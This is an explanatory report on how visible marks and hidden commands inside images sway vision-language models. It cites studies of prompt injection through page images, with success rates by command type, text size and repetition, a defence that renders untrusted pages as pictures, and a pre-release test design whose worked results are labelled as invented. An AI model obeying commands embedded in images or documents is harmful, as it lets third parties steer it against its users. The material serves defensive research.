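Some marks contain an instruction, like the printed "Rate this image as 8/10" that changed the scores small models gave. Ideally, a model would treat such words as part of the picture and take instructions only from the user and the developer.

Current models already, to some extent, give instructions inside images less weight than instructions in text. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) gave six VLMs two conflicting instructions, one as text and one inside an image. The models followed the text instruction 2 to 300 times as often as the one in the image. They could read the images, since they followed nearly every image instruction that came alone.

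Zhang and colleagues turned this into a defence called Pictionary, which converts untrusted documents and web pages into pictures of their text before the model reads them. In a test with commands hidden in documents, the attack success rate fell from 75.0% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 98.2% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A harder test used banking tasks and attackers who could adapt to the defence, including seven experts who worked a total of 144 hours. The worst-case success rate against GPT-5.4 mini still fell from 83.3% to 31.0%.

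The defence lowered the success of two of the three models tested by 9 to 10 points on a set of software-engineering tasks, where every character matters. It also does not protect against commands that were in an image from the start, such as those in a mark on a photograph.

The preference for text may not last. Zhang and colleagues found that it was largely absent in models before instruction training, and that it weakened when they trained a model on harmless instructions in images. A developer who trains an agent to follow on-screen directions could weaken the preference by accident.

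How well a model resists a hidden command also depends on what the command is. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, hid commands in 191 documents and gave six models each document as text and as page images. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a command to add a line to the answer worked 73.8% of the time as text and 5.0% as an image. A command to replace the whole answer worked 98.7% of the time as text and 78.0% as an image. The models could often copy out commands they did not follow, so poor reading doesn't explain all the failed attacks.

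A model that ignored every command in a picture could still be misled by a mark. The label "AI-generated" isn't a command, but a model can still take it as evidence.

### Changing the mark itself

The wording of a mark probably matters more than its style. In a preliminary experiment for *QuISE*, the researchers changed the misleading words in 600 pictures and averaged the accuracy of two models:

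| Version of the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original misleading words | 57.1% |
| Same words, but blurred, fainter, rotated, smaller or in another typeface | 64.6% |
| Meaning changed or removed, for example with random letters | 86.6% |
| No added words | 88.9% |

A further experiment showed that words had much less influence when they were irrelevant to the question, whether or not they fitted the picture. So a designer can't find a wording that is harmless for every question. "AI-generated" should have little effect when a user asks how many people are in a picture, but it is directly relevant when the user asks whether the picture is real. More precise wording, such as "sky edited with AI", might prevent some wrong conclusions about the rest of a photograph, but it also takes up more space.

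Larger text tends to have more influence. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the type on their page images from 20 to 32 pixels, the success rate of the command to replace the answer rose by more than 25 percentage points on Qwen. Increasing the image width from 704 to 1,280 pixels had a similar effect. Provenance marks contain no commands, so the effect may differ in size, but a model must be able to read a mark before the mark's meaning can affect it.

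A smaller mark would hide less of the image and probably influence models less, but people would also miss it more often. Some lawmakers want larger marks. Young and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal in India for identifiers that cover 10% of an image. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, that is the area of about 128 of the 1,296 patches Claude divides it into.

A mark's position involves a similar conflict. On documents, watermarks caused fewer errors when they were away from the text. A label in a strip below a photograph would hide none of it, but anyone could crop off the strip and keep the whole photograph. A label across the middle is hard to crop out because it covers the part people want to keep, but a model is also most likely to need that part.

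Repeating a mark makes it more likely that a copy will survive cropping, but each copy covers more of the image and can increase the mark's influence on the model. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a second copy of a command to reformat the answer made Qwen follow it 24 percentage points more often. Repeating a command to add a line made little difference.

A designer could also try making a mark that people can read and models can't. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues tested a typeface that puts one message in sharp outlines and another in soft shading over the same area. Ten people read the shaded message correctly in 96.3% of the images. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read it in at most 1%, even when the prompt explained where to look.

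This would be a fragile way to keep a label from influencing models. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels removed the outlines, and the models then read the shaded message in 94% to 100% of cases. At full size, the models still read the outlined words, which could also mislead them. Hiding an accurate "AI-generated" label from a model would remove evidence that it may need.

Visual changes also don't help people who can't see the mark. Ide and colleagues cite research in which misinformation labels on social media were ineffective for 72.4% of visually impaired users. A label in the text of a web page could reach both screen reader users and AI agents that read the page instead of a screenshot. It also wouldn't cover any of the picture.

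Young and colleagues recommend that regulators support one standard visible mark with the same meaning everywhere. They don't expect it to be secure, since even novices can remove visible marks. OpenAI says hidden signals don't replace any visible labels the law may require, so designers will still have to make visible marks.

### A test before release

A company can find out how a label affects a model before releasing it. Suppose it plans to print "AI-generated" on pictures. It takes 1,000 AI-generated pictures, writes a question about each, and gives a model every picture in four versions:

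| Version | Label | What a comparison with the clean version measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | (baseline) |
| Marked | "AI-generated" | The full effect of an accurate label |
| Falsely marked | "Camera photograph" | The effect of a false claim |
| Meaningless | Random letters of the same size, in the same type and place | The effect of covering and distraction |

The difference between the model's results with the accurate label and with the random letters shows how much the label's meaning contributes. The company should also repeat the test with real photographs, where the label "AI-generated" is false. It should ask more than one kind of question, because a label that helps a model recognise AI-generated pictures may still make it worse at counting the people in them.

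Here are invented results for counting questions, with the clean version compared with the accurate label:

| | Right with the label | Wrong with the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 740 | 60 |
| **Wrong without it** | 20 | 180 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, a net loss of 4 percentage points. To check whether this could be chance, the company can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 920 answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. If b answers turned wrong and c turned right,

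χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 20)² / 80 = 20

If the label made no difference, each of the 80 changed answers would be as likely to turn right as wrong, so we would expect about 40 of each. Chance alone pushes the statistic above 3.84 in about one test in 20, and to 20 or higher in fewer than one in 100,000, so the label almost certainly lowered accuracy. With only 100 pictures and the same proportions, 6 answers would turn wrong and 2 right. The statistic would then be 2, and the company couldn't rule out chance.

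The company can use the results from the other versions to decide what to change. If the random letters turn 58 answers wrong and 20 right, nearly all the harm comes from the label covering content or distracting the model, so a smaller label or another position may help. If they turn 21 wrong and 20 right, the harm comes mainly from the label's meaning, and moving it probably won't solve the problem.

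The company should publish both counts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the net figure. If a label made 300 right answers wrong and 300 wrong answers right, accuracy would stay the same and McNemar's statistic would be zero, even though 600 of the 1,000 answers had changed. Running the clean version twice would show how many changes to expect from the model's randomness alone.

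*QuISE* also tested the defence by Qraitem and colleagues in which the model describes any text in the picture. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points because the losses and gains nearly cancelled out. The defence turned 7.0% of the right answers (about 436) wrong and about 370 wrong answers right.

A label that works on the original picture may fail after people share the picture. Wu and colleagues say that companies must test whether hidden signals survive cropping, re-encoding and messaging apps. Visible labels need the same testing, so testers should also show the model screenshots and reduced copies of the four versions.

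A company has an interest in its own label doing well, so an outside assessor could run this test on several companies' labels, using the same pictures and models, and repeat it when a major new model comes out. Fábrega and colleagues argue that government action could make it easier to assess marking tools independently.
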